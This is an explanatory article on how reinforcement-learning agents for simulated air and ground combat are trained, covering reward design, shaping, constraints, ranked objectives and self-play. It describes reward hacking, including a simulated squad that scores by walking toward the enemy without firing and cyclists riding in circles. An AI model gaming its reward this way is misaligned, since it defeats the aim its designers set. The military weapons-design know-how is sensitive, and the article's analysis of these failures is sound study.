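# Self-learned tactics, emergent coordination and objective functions in military reinforcement-learning agents

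## What a reinforcement-learning combat agent is

A reinforcement-learning combat agent is a computer program that controls a military platform, usually a simulated fighter aircraft, using a decision rule it learned through trial and error rather than one its designers wrote. The designers build a simulator and choose a reward function, which assigns numerical rewards to events in the simulator. They then run a very large number of engagements while an algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward. This method, reinforcement learning (RL), had already produced programs that beat expert humans at Go and StarCraft II. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons RL suits simulated dogfights: the rules are fixed, they translate easily into rewards, and the simulation runs much faster than real time.

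Most of the research is aimed at pilot training, where learned agents would fly the opposing aircraft so that instructors don't have to control them by hand. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) sorts the literature into 24 groups of studies, 19 of which use reinforcement learning. Thirteen of the 24 are meant for training and seven for uncrewed combat aircraft. A few are meant for mission planning or developing tactics, where a program with few restrictions may try things that pilots have not. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to wargames. AI pilots have also flown real aircraft, including an F-16 that carried the Secretary of the Air Force in May 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

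### Scripted opponents and learned ones

In the older way of making a simulated enemy, developers ask experienced pilots what they would do, turn the answers into a conceptual model, and code the model as a decision tree (a chain of if-then questions) or a finite-state machine (a list of situations, each with a fixed response and conditions for moving to another). Gorton and colleagues point out that this process is laborious and loses knowledge at each step. Pilots who train against the result face predictable opponents.

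The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built opponents of both kinds for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2019–2020 competition in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s one against one. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, sponsored the competition. DeMay and colleagues describe the opponents as a ladder. "Zombie", on the bottom rung, flies straight and level at a fixed speed. "Rosie" makes small changes of altitude and speed on a timer. Some of the basic agents react to the enemy by simple rules, such as flying straight at it at maximum speed if it is more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off. "BUD FSM" is a state machine that identifies the kind of fight it is in and applies a scripted response. A scripted agent of this type might respond to an opponent closing from behind with a "flare", cutting its speed sharply so that the opponent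 overshoots. A person who knew the manoeuvre would have written both the condition and the response in advance.

AlphaMav0, at the top, contains no such list. APL trained it by self-play, against copies of itself, without human input. If AlphaMav0 braked with an enemy behind it, it would do so because braking in similar positions had led to higher scores in training. APL labels BUD FSM a novice pilot and AlphaMav0 an expert, but these labels describe what each agent was supposed to simulate and are not test results.

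Designers give up legibility when they use a learning agent. An engineer can read a state machine and find the line that caused a manoeuvre, but the reasons for a neural network's actions are only implicit in its weights, and three-quarters of the studies in the survey use neural networks. In return, designers hope to gain a different way of specifying behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, Källström and Heintz (2019) want instructors to state the goals and characteristics of a simulated pilot and leave the programming of its behaviour to the learning algorithm. The algorithm receives only one number per time step, so that number has to express everything the instructor wants.

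### One pass through the training loop

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's entry, in enough detail to follow the loop step by step. The agent came second in the tournament and won all five of its fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Three of its policies fly the aircraft, and a fourth, the policy selector, picks which of the three is in control.

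The loop begins with an observation, a list of numbers that the simulator passes to the agent fifty times per simulated second. The list gives the agent's own position, velocity, attitude, fuel, thrust and remaining health, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health. Unlike any pilot, the agent always has the enemy's exact position, because the numbers contain no sensor noise.

The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is a function $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. For PHANG-MAN's flying policies, an action is a setting of aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. JSBSim, an open-source flight model, then calculates where the aircraft will be a fiftieth of a second later.

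The reward follows. There is no trigger in this simulation. An aircraft does damage by holding its opponent inside a cone two degrees wide that extends from its nose, at a distance $d$ of between 500 and 3,000 feet, and the damage per second is

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}.$$

The damage rate is 1 per second at 500 feet, one half at 1,750 feet, and zero at 3,000 feet. The simulator's own reward depends only on damage dealt, so an agent early in training that cannot yet point its nose at the opponent may never receive any. Pope and colleagues therefore added other rewards, such as one for closing on the opponent from behind.

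Finally, the learning algorithm updates the agent. Each step of experience (what the agent observed, what it did, the reward it received and what it observed next) goes into a memory that holds up to five million steps. The algorithm draws 256 of them at a time and uses them to adjust two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy itself, and the update shifts it towards actions for which the critic's estimate is high. The algorithm also adds a small bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy trying alternatives instead of settling on the first thing that works.

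The loop then repeats. A fight lasts at most 300 seconds, which allows up to 15,000 decisions, and a single training run included tens of thousands of fights. The flying policies took up to a month to reach their best performance.

### Return, discount and value

A turn that costs a little reward now may set up a shot ten seconds later, so an algorithm that looked only at the next number would learn very little. RL algorithms work with the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, in which later rewards count for less:

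$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Because the policy and the simulator may both involve chance, the same state can lead to different returns, and training aims at the average, the expected return. The value function gives that average for each state, on the assumption that the agent goes on following policy $\pi$:

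$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right].$$

The critic in PHANG-MAN estimates a close relative, the value of taking a particular action first and following the policy after that. The objective function is whatever quantity training maximises, in most systems the expected return from the start of an episode. (For PHANG-MAN it also includes the bonus for randomness.)

The discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, affects an agent's tactics. Pope and colleagues set it at 0.99. The policies that steer the aircraft make fifty decisions a second, so a reward one second away counts for $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, of its full value. A reward five seconds away counts for about 8%, and one ten seconds away for less than 1%. The policy selector uses the same factor but makes only ten decisions a second, so a reward ten seconds away still counts for about 37%. The steering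 policies therefore have almost no incentive to accept a bad position now for a good one half a minute later, unless the reward function also rewards the steps in between.

Long delays between actions and rewards make learning harder even with a discount factor close to 1. Källström and Heintz note that in air combat the rewards for the most important goals tend to be rare and late, such as a single reward at the end of the scenario if the agent has won. The algorithm then has to determine which of several thousand actions contributed to that reward.

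### Several agents at once

The standard mathematical model for one learner in a fully visible world is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a reward function and a discount factor. A one-against-one dogfight fits the model if the opponent counts as part of the environment. This simplification is harder to justify once several aircraft are learning or have to work together.

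The Markov game extends the model to $n$ agents. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it for fights of three against three between mixed teams of F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks. Agent $i$ has its own observations, its own policy $\pi^i$ and its own reward function $R^i$, and it maximises

$$V^i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^i(S_t, \mathbf{A}_t, S_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right].$$

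The important change is the bold $\mathbf{A}_t$, which stands for the actions of all the agents at time $t$. Each aircraft's reward now depends on what the other five do, so no policy is good or bad by itself. A policy that scores well beside a cautious wingman may score badly beside a reckless one, and the wingman's policy may also change during training.

The game is also partially observable, so no agent sees the whole state. In Selmonaj and colleagues' system, the policy that chooses an aircraft's behaviour receives information only about that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest friend. Each agent then acts on its own observation, using its own policy.

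The definition of a Markov game does not require the agents to cooperate. Their reward functions can be identical, which makes the agents a team in the strict sense, or exactly opposed, as in a duel, or anything in between. Gorton and colleagues surveyed 24 groups of studies, eight of which train several agents together.

### Learning normally stops before use

A policy usually learns in simulation and does not change after training. Selmonaj and colleagues, for example, trained their agents in a simulator they had built around JSBSim, then ran them in VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulation tool. It is also common to freeze parts of a system during training. The Lockheed Martin team fixed the weights of its three flying policies before training the selector that switches between them, because a selector has trouble learning to use policies that keep changing.

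Once the weights are frozen, the agent maps observations to actions without using the reward function, which is part of the training software. An agent in use is therefore applying a rule that scored well during training, and the training method does not guarantee that it is calculating how to raise its score.

A frozen policy can still respond to new situations, and some can also respond to what happened a moment ago. One of the systems in the survey feeds its network the five previous time steps along with the current one. Such an agent may adjust to its opponent during a fight, which an observer could easily call learning even though the network's weights do not change.

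Dynamic scripting, a method its inventors designed for video game characters, is a partial exception. People write a stock of if-then rules, and the algorithm draws from it at random to make the agent's script for each encounter. After the encounter, it raises the weights of rules that went with high rewards and lowers the others, so the successful rules appear more often in later scripts. Two of the groups in the survey have applied the method to simulated opponents for pilot training. The algorithm could keep adjusting the weights while human pilots train against these opponents. Letting an armed aircraft keep learning in operation would be a far larger step, and dynamic scripting is not evidence that anyone has taken it.

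### What "sets its own objectives" can mean

The statement that such agents set their own objectives combines several claims that need different amounts of proof.

"Self-learned" may mean only that the agent chooses its tactics. One of PHANG-MAN's three flying policies has a reward function that rewards a position behind the opponent's tail. For the other two, the "shooters", Pope and colleagues replaced that term with one that depends only on how well the agent's nose points at the enemy. The shooters learned to attack from every side, including head on. The designers did not write a head-on attack, but they did write the reward functions, and the removal of the tail-position term accounts for the result.

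An agent may also acquire sub-goals, intermediate aims that serve the objective. The high-level "commander" policy that Selmonaj and colleagues trained receives reward for kills and loses it when its aircraft crashes or is shot down. It gets no reward for keeping its distance from the enemy, but it can switch on a lower-level behaviour called "defend", which was trained with a separate reward function to increase that distance. In this case people supplied the sub-goal and the commander learned when to use it. Training can also produce sub-goals that nobody specified.

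The strongest reading is that the agent's final objective changes, so that it ends up working towards something its designers never set. Reward functions did change during the PHANG-MAN project, several times, but people changed them. Experts, among them a former pilot and an Air Force officer, watched recorded fights, and the team reworked the rewards until the behaviour suited them. The training loop itself has no step at which the agent could do this. The update alters the weights of the networks, and the reward function sits outside them in the simulator's code. (An agent can of course work towards something its designers did not want without any such change, if the reward function expressed the wrong aim from the start.)

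Designers should expect successful training to produce new tactics and new sub-goals. A surprising manoeuvre is not evidence that an agent's final objective has changed, because training with an unchanged reward function routinely produces such manoeuvres. A changed objective would need separate evidence, such as a record of a reward-function edit that no person made.

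## How a military aim is turned into a reward function

A commander may want enemy fighters out of an area without losing many aircraft. To turn that aim into a reward function that a learning algorithm can use, someone has to decide which events in the simulator count and how much weight each gets. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, van Oijen and Toubman (2021) call for a performance standard drawn from expert knowledge, which the training system compares with the agent's behaviour to produce rewards.

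### A reward for winning alone

The simplest reward function gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Its advantage is that it favours tactics only through their results. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) starts with a reward of this kind, given at the end of the fight: +1000 for victory, −1000 for defeat and 0 otherwise. Multiplying every reward by 1000 does not change the ranking of policies. The study then adds other terms, on the grounds that a final reward alone often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable.

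Suppose an untrained agent wins one fight in a thousand. The other 999 fights all produce the same reward, so the algorithm can't learn from them that almost getting a shot is better than flying into the ground. When the agent does win, the algorithm still has to identify which decisions led to the win (the credit assignment problem), and that takes a great many fights. Training on results alone is still possible. According to the same study, Piao and colleagues trained agents for combat beyond visual range using only rewards for kills.

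### Shaping the reward

Most designers use reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning before the outcome is known. If $R$ is the original reward function and $F$ the added one, the agent trains on $R' = R + F$. It may then learn to collect $F$ at the expense of $R$.

The standard example of a reward that goes wrong involves a bicycle. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, Klassen (2016) imagines a rider who loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designers add 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the rider can keep gaining points by going forward and back without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998. They rewarded a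 simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away from it, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

The reward function for a planning tool in development at the US Army Cyber Institute gives more for approaching the enemy than it takes away for retreating (Corbett, 2026, *AGAMOTTO*). In the tool, a simulated squad of about ten soldiers learns to attack and destroy an enemy squad. The squad gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and loses 5 if it is destroyed itself. It gains 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and loses 0.50 for each friendly soldier killed. It also gains 0.002 for every decision that takes it closer to the enemy and loses 0.0008 for every decision that takes it farther away, so a step forward and a step back add 0.0012 to its score. At one decision per step, a squad that paced back and forth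 for the full 5,000 steps of an episode would collect 3 points, and one that walked steadily towards a distant enemy could collect 10, in both cases without firing a shot.

Corbett trained the squad under five settings, and in four of them it killed nobody. Three of those four still averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points per episode. One of the three had no bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, and apart from kills the only thing in the reward table that earns points is getting closer, so its 8.20 points must have come almost entirely from walking. The one setting that did produce kills averaged 2.04 points. Corbett blames early convergence on a locally good path, which is compatible with this arithmetic: approaching the enemy was the locally good thing to do. With one run per setting the comparison is rough, and the run with kills had the rewards for individual casualties switched off. The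 lowest score, 1.77, did go to the run that a platoon leader would also have put last, with no kills and the heaviest losses. But the only run with any kills scored far below three runs that had none. (Earning high reward in a way that defeats its purpose is known as reward hacking.)

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids the trap. The designers give each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which might be higher the closer an aircraft is to a firing position. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

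$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted sum of these rewards is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, and if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that the second-best and third-best policies also keep their rank, which matters because training rarely finds the best one. In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses 3 extra points, and going forward and back again loses 2 points, as it did without shaping.

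The course notes *Reward Shaping* report a partial converse from the 1999 paper, which is that potential-based terms are the only additive ones guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the designers place no restriction on how states can follow one another. Another term might be harmless in a particular simulator, but the designers would have to show that it is.

The theorem covers only which policy is best, so it doesn't guarantee what an agent will have learned when the computing budget runs out. The choice of potential greatly affects how fast the agent learns. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, because the best move would then show up in the immediate reward. Anyone who had that function would have no need to train, so designers use estimates. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crosses a grid on which 80% of its moves succeed, and the potential is minus the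 number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

Two air-combat studies from 2026 depart from the theorem on potential-based shaping. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) rewards a drone for closing on its target by $-\lambda(d_t - d_{t-1})$, where $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight, and calls the term potential-based. The formula omits the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\Phi = -\lambda d$, it equals the correct shaping term minus $\lambda(1-\gamma)d_t$, which is zero only when $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the drone loses a small amount of reward at every step, equal to 1% of $\lambda$ times its distance from the target. This penalty might be enough to make it fly through a defended area it would otherwise have avoided, depending on the other weights.

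*DRG-MAPPO* (2026) goes further from the theorem, with a reward for being in a good position rather than for getting into one:

$$r_{\text{adv}} = \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right) e^{-d/D_{\max}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the nearest enemy, $d$ is the distance to that enemy and $D_{\max}$ is the maximum engagement range. An aircraft that flies straight at an enemy from a tenth of that range receives about 0.9 per step, before weighting, for as long as it stays there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying there forever would give a total discounted reward of about 90. If a kill ended the fight and gave a smaller reward than that, the best policy would be to follow the enemy and never shoot. Designers can avoid this problem by making the study's rewards for kills and for winning large enough, but the theorem no longer guarantees that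 it won't occur.

Designers sometimes want the reward to change which policy is best. Selmonaj and colleagues give a larger reward for a kill the further behind the enemy the attacker is, which builds a preference about tactics into the objective. This is fine as long as the designers know they are defining part of the aim and not just helping the agent learn.

### The price of an aircraft

Even a reward function without shaping contains a judgment about tactics if it has more than one term. Consider an illustrative example with invented probabilities. A kill earns +1 and the loss of one's own aircraft costs $c$. A head-on attack kills the enemy with probability 0.6 and loses the aircraft with probability 0.3. A patient approach kills with probability 0.35 and loses with probability 0.05. The expected values are

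$$V_{\text{head-on}} = 0.6 - 0.3c, \qquad V_{\text{patient}} = 0.35 - 0.05c.$$

The head-on attack and the patient approach are both worth 0.30 when $c = 1$, meaning the penalty for a loss equals the reward for a kill. If the penalty is half the reward, the head-on attack is better, at 0.45 to 0.325. If the penalty is twice the reward, the head-on attack is worth 0 and the patient approach 0.25. The aircraft, the enemy and the algorithm are the same in both cases. A trained agent that seems reckless may therefore have learned its task well, but from designers who set a low penalty for losses.

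Published reward functions set a ratio between the penalty for friendly losses and the reward for enemy losses, whether or not anyone debated it. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), a simulation environment for air combat, gives +200 for shooting down an enemy and −200 for being shot down by a missile, so $c = 1$, the value at which the two tactics tie. In Corbett's table, the penalty for losing a friendly soldier is about 1.1 times the reward for an enemy soldier. In the example here, one can work out in advance which tactic a given ratio will favour. Designers can't, because they don't know the probabilities until the agent has found the tactics.

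Leaving an outcome out of the reward function gives it a weight of zero. Suppose the head-on attack also has a 0.1 chance of hitting an airliner. With a penalty $k$ for hitting one, the attack's value is $0.6 - 0.3c - 0.1k$, and at $c = 0.5$ the patient approach is better for any $k$ above 1.25. Designers who never thought of airliners have in effect set $k = 0$, and since the agent has no background knowledge that airliners matter, training will favour the head-on attack however likely it is to hit one.

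*BVR Sim* (2026), an open environment for training agents to fight beyond visual range, computes the reward as a weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j w_j r_{i,j}$, with terms for distance, altitude, missile launches, evasion, survival, final result and several other things. Setting a weight to zero switches its term off. The environment reports each term separately for diagnosis, and users can see which terms are off, but it cannot show them objectives for which nobody wrote a term. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) describe how such omissions can matter in a military setting, where units that earn reward only for eliminating enemies may put that ahead of avoiding casualties or completing the mission.

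### Rewarding the shot instead of the hit

A reward function can contain the right events and still teach badly because of luck. A pilot can take a good shot and miss, or take a poor one and hit. If the reward depends on hits, the algorithm will sometimes punish the first pilot and reinforce the second. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015), in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, tried rewarding simulated pilots for the probability that their missiles would hit. Their formula is

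$$r(a', m') = \Big(1 - \sum_{a,m} r(a, m)\Big)\, P_k(m'),$$

where $m'$ is the missile that has just reached its target, $a'$ is the agent that fired it, $P_k$ is its probability of kill, and the sum covers rewards from earlier missiles. The probability falls in a straight line with distance flown, from 1 at the launch point to 0 at 80 kilometres. A first missile that flies 20 kilometres has a kill probability of 0.75 and earns 0.75. If a second then flies 40 kilometres, its probability is 0.5, but only 0.25 of the reward is left, so it earns 0.125. The team wanted the first missile to count most because it may decide the fight.

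In the experiment, two blue fighters modelled on the F-16 met one red fighter on patrol. The blue pilots learned by dynamic scripting, which draws on a stock of pre-written rules. Red used one of three scripted tactics, or switched among them whenever it lost. Toubman and colleagues compared three reward functions. The first gave 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second, from their earlier work, was a weighted sum based on expert knowledge, with three-quarters of the weight on winning, an eighth on time and an eighth on missiles used. The third was the probability-of-kill reward. Each combination of tactic and reward function got 150 separate learning runs of 100 fights, or 300 where the blue pilots were still improving.

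After learning had levelled off, the probability-of-kill reward led in every case:

| Red's tactic | Lead over the expert-weighted reward | Lead over the win-or-lose reward |
|---|---|---|
| Default patrol | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| Evading missiles | 18.1% | 15.0% |
| Firing from close range | 19.4% | 12.4% |
| Mixed | 15.1% | 11.0% |

Against the evading opponent, where luck mattered most, blue's share of wins rose from about 30% to over 70% during training. Of the two older reward functions, the expert-weighted one, which drew on knowledge of what good pilots care about, did worse than plain win-or-lose against three of the four tactics. The team suspected that the problem was balancing its elements against one another.

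Training maximises average reward, so replacing a hit with its probability removes noise without changing the aim, but only if the probability is right. Here it was right because the simulator used the same straight-line formula to decide which missiles hit. An optimistic model of a real missile would teach pilots to take shots that miss. Toubman and colleagues call their model highly abstracted, and work on better ones continues. *PoKER* (2026), for example, uses machine learning to estimate the kill probability of air-to-air missiles. It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over from agents that recombine pre-written rules to neural networks that fly the aircraft directly.

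### Objectives in words

When an agent is trained with a single fixed reward function, a commander who changes priorities needs a newly trained agent. Möbius and colleagues, of Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces, tried to avoid this by giving the agent its objective as text. Their agent commands up to ten companies in ReLeGSim, a turn-based simulation of battalion-level fighting in which an attacker tries to take an area and a defender tries to hold it. The network receives the operator's current priority along with the map and tables of friendly and enemy forces. An operator can first order the agent to move hidden to a certain area and then, once the enemy appears, order it to destroy all enemy forces.

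Each phrase has a corresponding reward function. Training starts with one fixed objective and some helper rewards. Later the program picks one or more objectives at random, shows them to the agent as text, and computes the reward from those objectives, with weights if there are several. The network thus learns to connect a phrase with the behaviour that scored well when that phrase was present. The agent's orders are also text, assembled from 22 tokens such as "attack", "move", "artillery" and the digits. Rules written by people with military knowledge then carry out the orders, and a filter blocks impossible ones, such as an order to a company that no longer exists.

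Training took seven days and a billion simulation steps on one server with two graphics cards. The same policy moves its companies differently when the priority is to attack as quickly as possible than when it is to keep its own losses low. Prioritising low losses is usually the better way to win. An agent trained on three priorities learned more slowly at first than one trained on a single priority, but later overtook it. Möbius and colleagues attribute this to wider exploration.

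This shows that one network can hold several objectives and switch between them. It is weaker evidence that the agent follows orders, since the demonstration gives only example maps and no rate of compliance. The phrase "as few own losses as possible" refers to whatever behaviour its reward function rewarded, not to the ordinary meaning of the words. If that function omitted wounded soldiers, for example, rewording the order would not make the agent take them into account.

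Doctrine enters mostly by routes other than the reward. The hand-written rules embody some of it. For fixed boundaries such as no-go areas, Möbius and colleagues suggest changing the simulation itself so that the agent cannot enter them. If entry is only penalised, the agent may still go in when the expected gain outweighs the penalty. Rewards for results also tend to lead agents away from doctrine. A win-or-lose reward permits two kinds of behaviour that Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, distinguishes by drawing on earlier work by Petty: non-doctrinal behaviour, which a human could produce but the force in question would not, and non-human behaviour, such as impossibly fast reactions.

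### Caps on cost

Designers who distrust exchange rates between kills and losses can take the losses out of the sum and limit them directly. In a constrained Markov decision process the agent has a return $J(\pi)$ to maximise and a separate expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ that must stay below a cap $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The usual way to solve this, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is to turn it into a problem without a constraint, called the Lagrangian:

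$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\, \big].$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current value of $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$, raising it when the cost exceeds the cap and lowering it when the cost is below the cap. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets $\lambda$ as the penalty for violating the constraint.

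In the dogfight example, suppose the return is the chance of a kill, the constraint applies to the chance of losing the aircraft, and the commander will accept losses in 10% of attacks. Attacking head-on every time exceeds that limit, while always using the patient approach stays below it. The best policy attacks head-on one time in five, which gives a loss rate of exactly 10% and a kill rate of 40%. At that point $\lambda = 1$, the value at which the two tactics tied before. The algorithm finds this weight on losses, which designers would otherwise have had to guess. They only have to state an acceptable loss rate, which commanders are more used to discussing.

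Designers who cap a cost still have to define the cost, choose the cap and decide what kind of cap it is. A 10% limit on average losses allows losses of 1% in daytime attacks and 19% in night attacks, if the two are equally common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes limits on an expected quantity from limits on a probability and limits that must hold in every state. Other rules are logical, such as "Never fire before identifying the target". An agent that breaks this rule in one engagement out of a hundred has failed to obey it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats norms as constraints on how an agent may pursue its mission, and points out that methods built for capping expected costs or risks are not designed to enforce logical rules.

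Researchers already use the Lagrangian method to train drones outside combat. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) trains one critic to predict reward and a second to predict the cost of collisions and near misses. Here, too, the designers set the tolerated cost in advance.

### Ranked objectives

A cap presupposes that somebody knows what level of safety is attainable. If the cap is too tight no policy satisfies it, and if it is too loose the agent will use up the slack. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, rank the objectives instead. The agent maximises the first, and only among the policies that do so does it maximise the second. In practice, training finds the best level $k_1$ that it can reach on the first objective $K_1$ and then solves

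$$\text{maximise } K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\tau$ is a small tolerance. This is again a constrained problem with a Lagrangian, but the limit comes out of training and not from the designers.

Ranking objectives constrains an agent severely. In the dogfight example, an agent that ranks its own survival first will always prefer the patient approach, whatever the enemy aircraft is worth. If it can also stay away, with no losses and no kills, it will always do that instead. A tolerance of 0.05 makes the patient approach eligible again, so this seemingly technical setting determines whether the agent fights at all.

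Something like this happened in the tests, which used small standard tasks. In a grid world with unsafe squares, one of the ranked algorithms was the safest but never earned any reward. Two other ranked algorithms were as safe as most competing methods and earned the most. In a simulation of a busy road junction, no algorithm collided less often than an agent that acted at random, but the ranked ones still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent at least makes progress on its second objective. If the first objective were sparing civilians and the second destroying a target, a commander would not want an agent that was failing at the first to make progress on the second.

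Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found further weaknesses in earlier ranked methods, including that some could fail to reach the goal state, and proposed fixes. These methods all require designers to supply a reward function for each objective, an order of priority and a tolerance. The order is easy to choose for most military purposes, unless two objectives conflict in a way that makes a strict order absurd.

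### Rewards learned from people

All these methods require someone to write down the objectives, but people often recognise good flying more easily than they can define it. The PHANG-MAN team relied on this when its experts watched recorded fights and reworked the rewards by hand. Preference-based learning automates this process. People compare examples of behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward.

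Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used human preferences to train small quadrotor drones to do aerobatics. They found that hand-written rewards agreed with human judgment only 60.7% of the time. Their method reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained on a shaped, hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method, and the learned manoeuvres worked on real drones without further training. Aerobatics suits the approach because looking right is a large part of the aim. A pilot can judge the flying in a recorded dogfight, but may be no better than anyone else at judging whether an unfamiliar tactic would win a war.

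A reward function can also be inferred from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm observes experts and looks for a reward function that would explain what they did. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. The shaping theorem implies this too. Adding any potential-based term to a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so no number of perfect demonstrations can distinguish the original function from the modified one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends that result to work out which other changes to a reward function leave the best policies unchanged. Potential-based differences are harmless because both functions recommend the same actions everywhere, but other differences that demonstrations don't reveal could be harmful. For example,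 a pilot who always attacks from behind may value the position itself or only the safety it brings. Recordings of fights in which that position is always safe won't show which, yet the two rewards could favour different actions against an aircraft that can fire backwards.

Air-combat researchers have tried several ways of learning from experts. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) lists one study that trained a network to copy pilots' control signals and another that used inverse reinforcement learning to obtain a shaped reward and speed up training. The quality of the expert limits these methods, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reports growing recognition that imperfect experts can introduce bias or errors. *BVR Sim* offers the actions of its own rule-based pilot, rather than a human's, as an expert signal, so an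 agent that imitates them reproduces the scripted behavior that learning was meant to replace.

Corbett proposes using the leader's own plan as the demonstration, since every small unit already has one. He considers generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains the agent until a second network can no longer distinguish its actions from the plan's. This method doesn't use the mission reward in the way ordinary RL does, so it would do little to help the agent improve on a mediocre plan. Corbett prefers advantage-weighted actor-critic, which copies the plan's actions more strongly the better they score on the mission reward, and can go beyond them. He has tested neither method. The one he prefers would also train on the same kind of reward table as before, including any reward for walking towards the enemy.

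## How training produces tactics that nobody wrote

A reward function ranks results, but an agent can only learn to beat the opponents it meets. An agent trained against "Zombie", the scripted F-16 that flies straight and level, can learn to catch a target but not to survive one that fights back. A better script helps until the agent has learned its weaknesses. Self-play, which trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, avoids that limit because the agent's opponents improve as it does. AlphaMav0, APL's strongest opponent in the AlphaDogfight Trials, learned this way in a framework called the Coliseum.

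### Inside the Coliseum

The Coliseum keeps a repository of earlier agents with frozen weights. According to DeMay and colleagues, the newest agent trains by fighting these frozen agents, and the software periodically calculates its win ratio. Once the ratio reaches the designers' target, a copy of the agent joins the repository and the agent in training moves up a version number. The process then repeats with one more opponent in the pool.

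The software draws opponents at random but favours the more skilled ones, so the agent spends little time on enemies it beat long ago. To estimate skill it uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo invented for chess. Elo's model treats a player's performance in any one game as a draw from a bell curve centred on the player's true skill $R$. If the curve has standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that A beats B is

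$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R_A - R_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On Elo's chess scale $\sigma$ is 200, so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time and a lead of 400 points about 92%. A rating is only reliable after many games.

The same goes for the win ratio that decides promotion. In *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments Through Neural Network-Informed Search*, Ganger and Leal (2022) used a similar rule for agents that jam each other's communications. They promoted a new version if it won more than 60% of ten games against the best one so far. If games between equally good versions were coin tosses, a new version that was only as good as the previous best would pass about 17% of the time.

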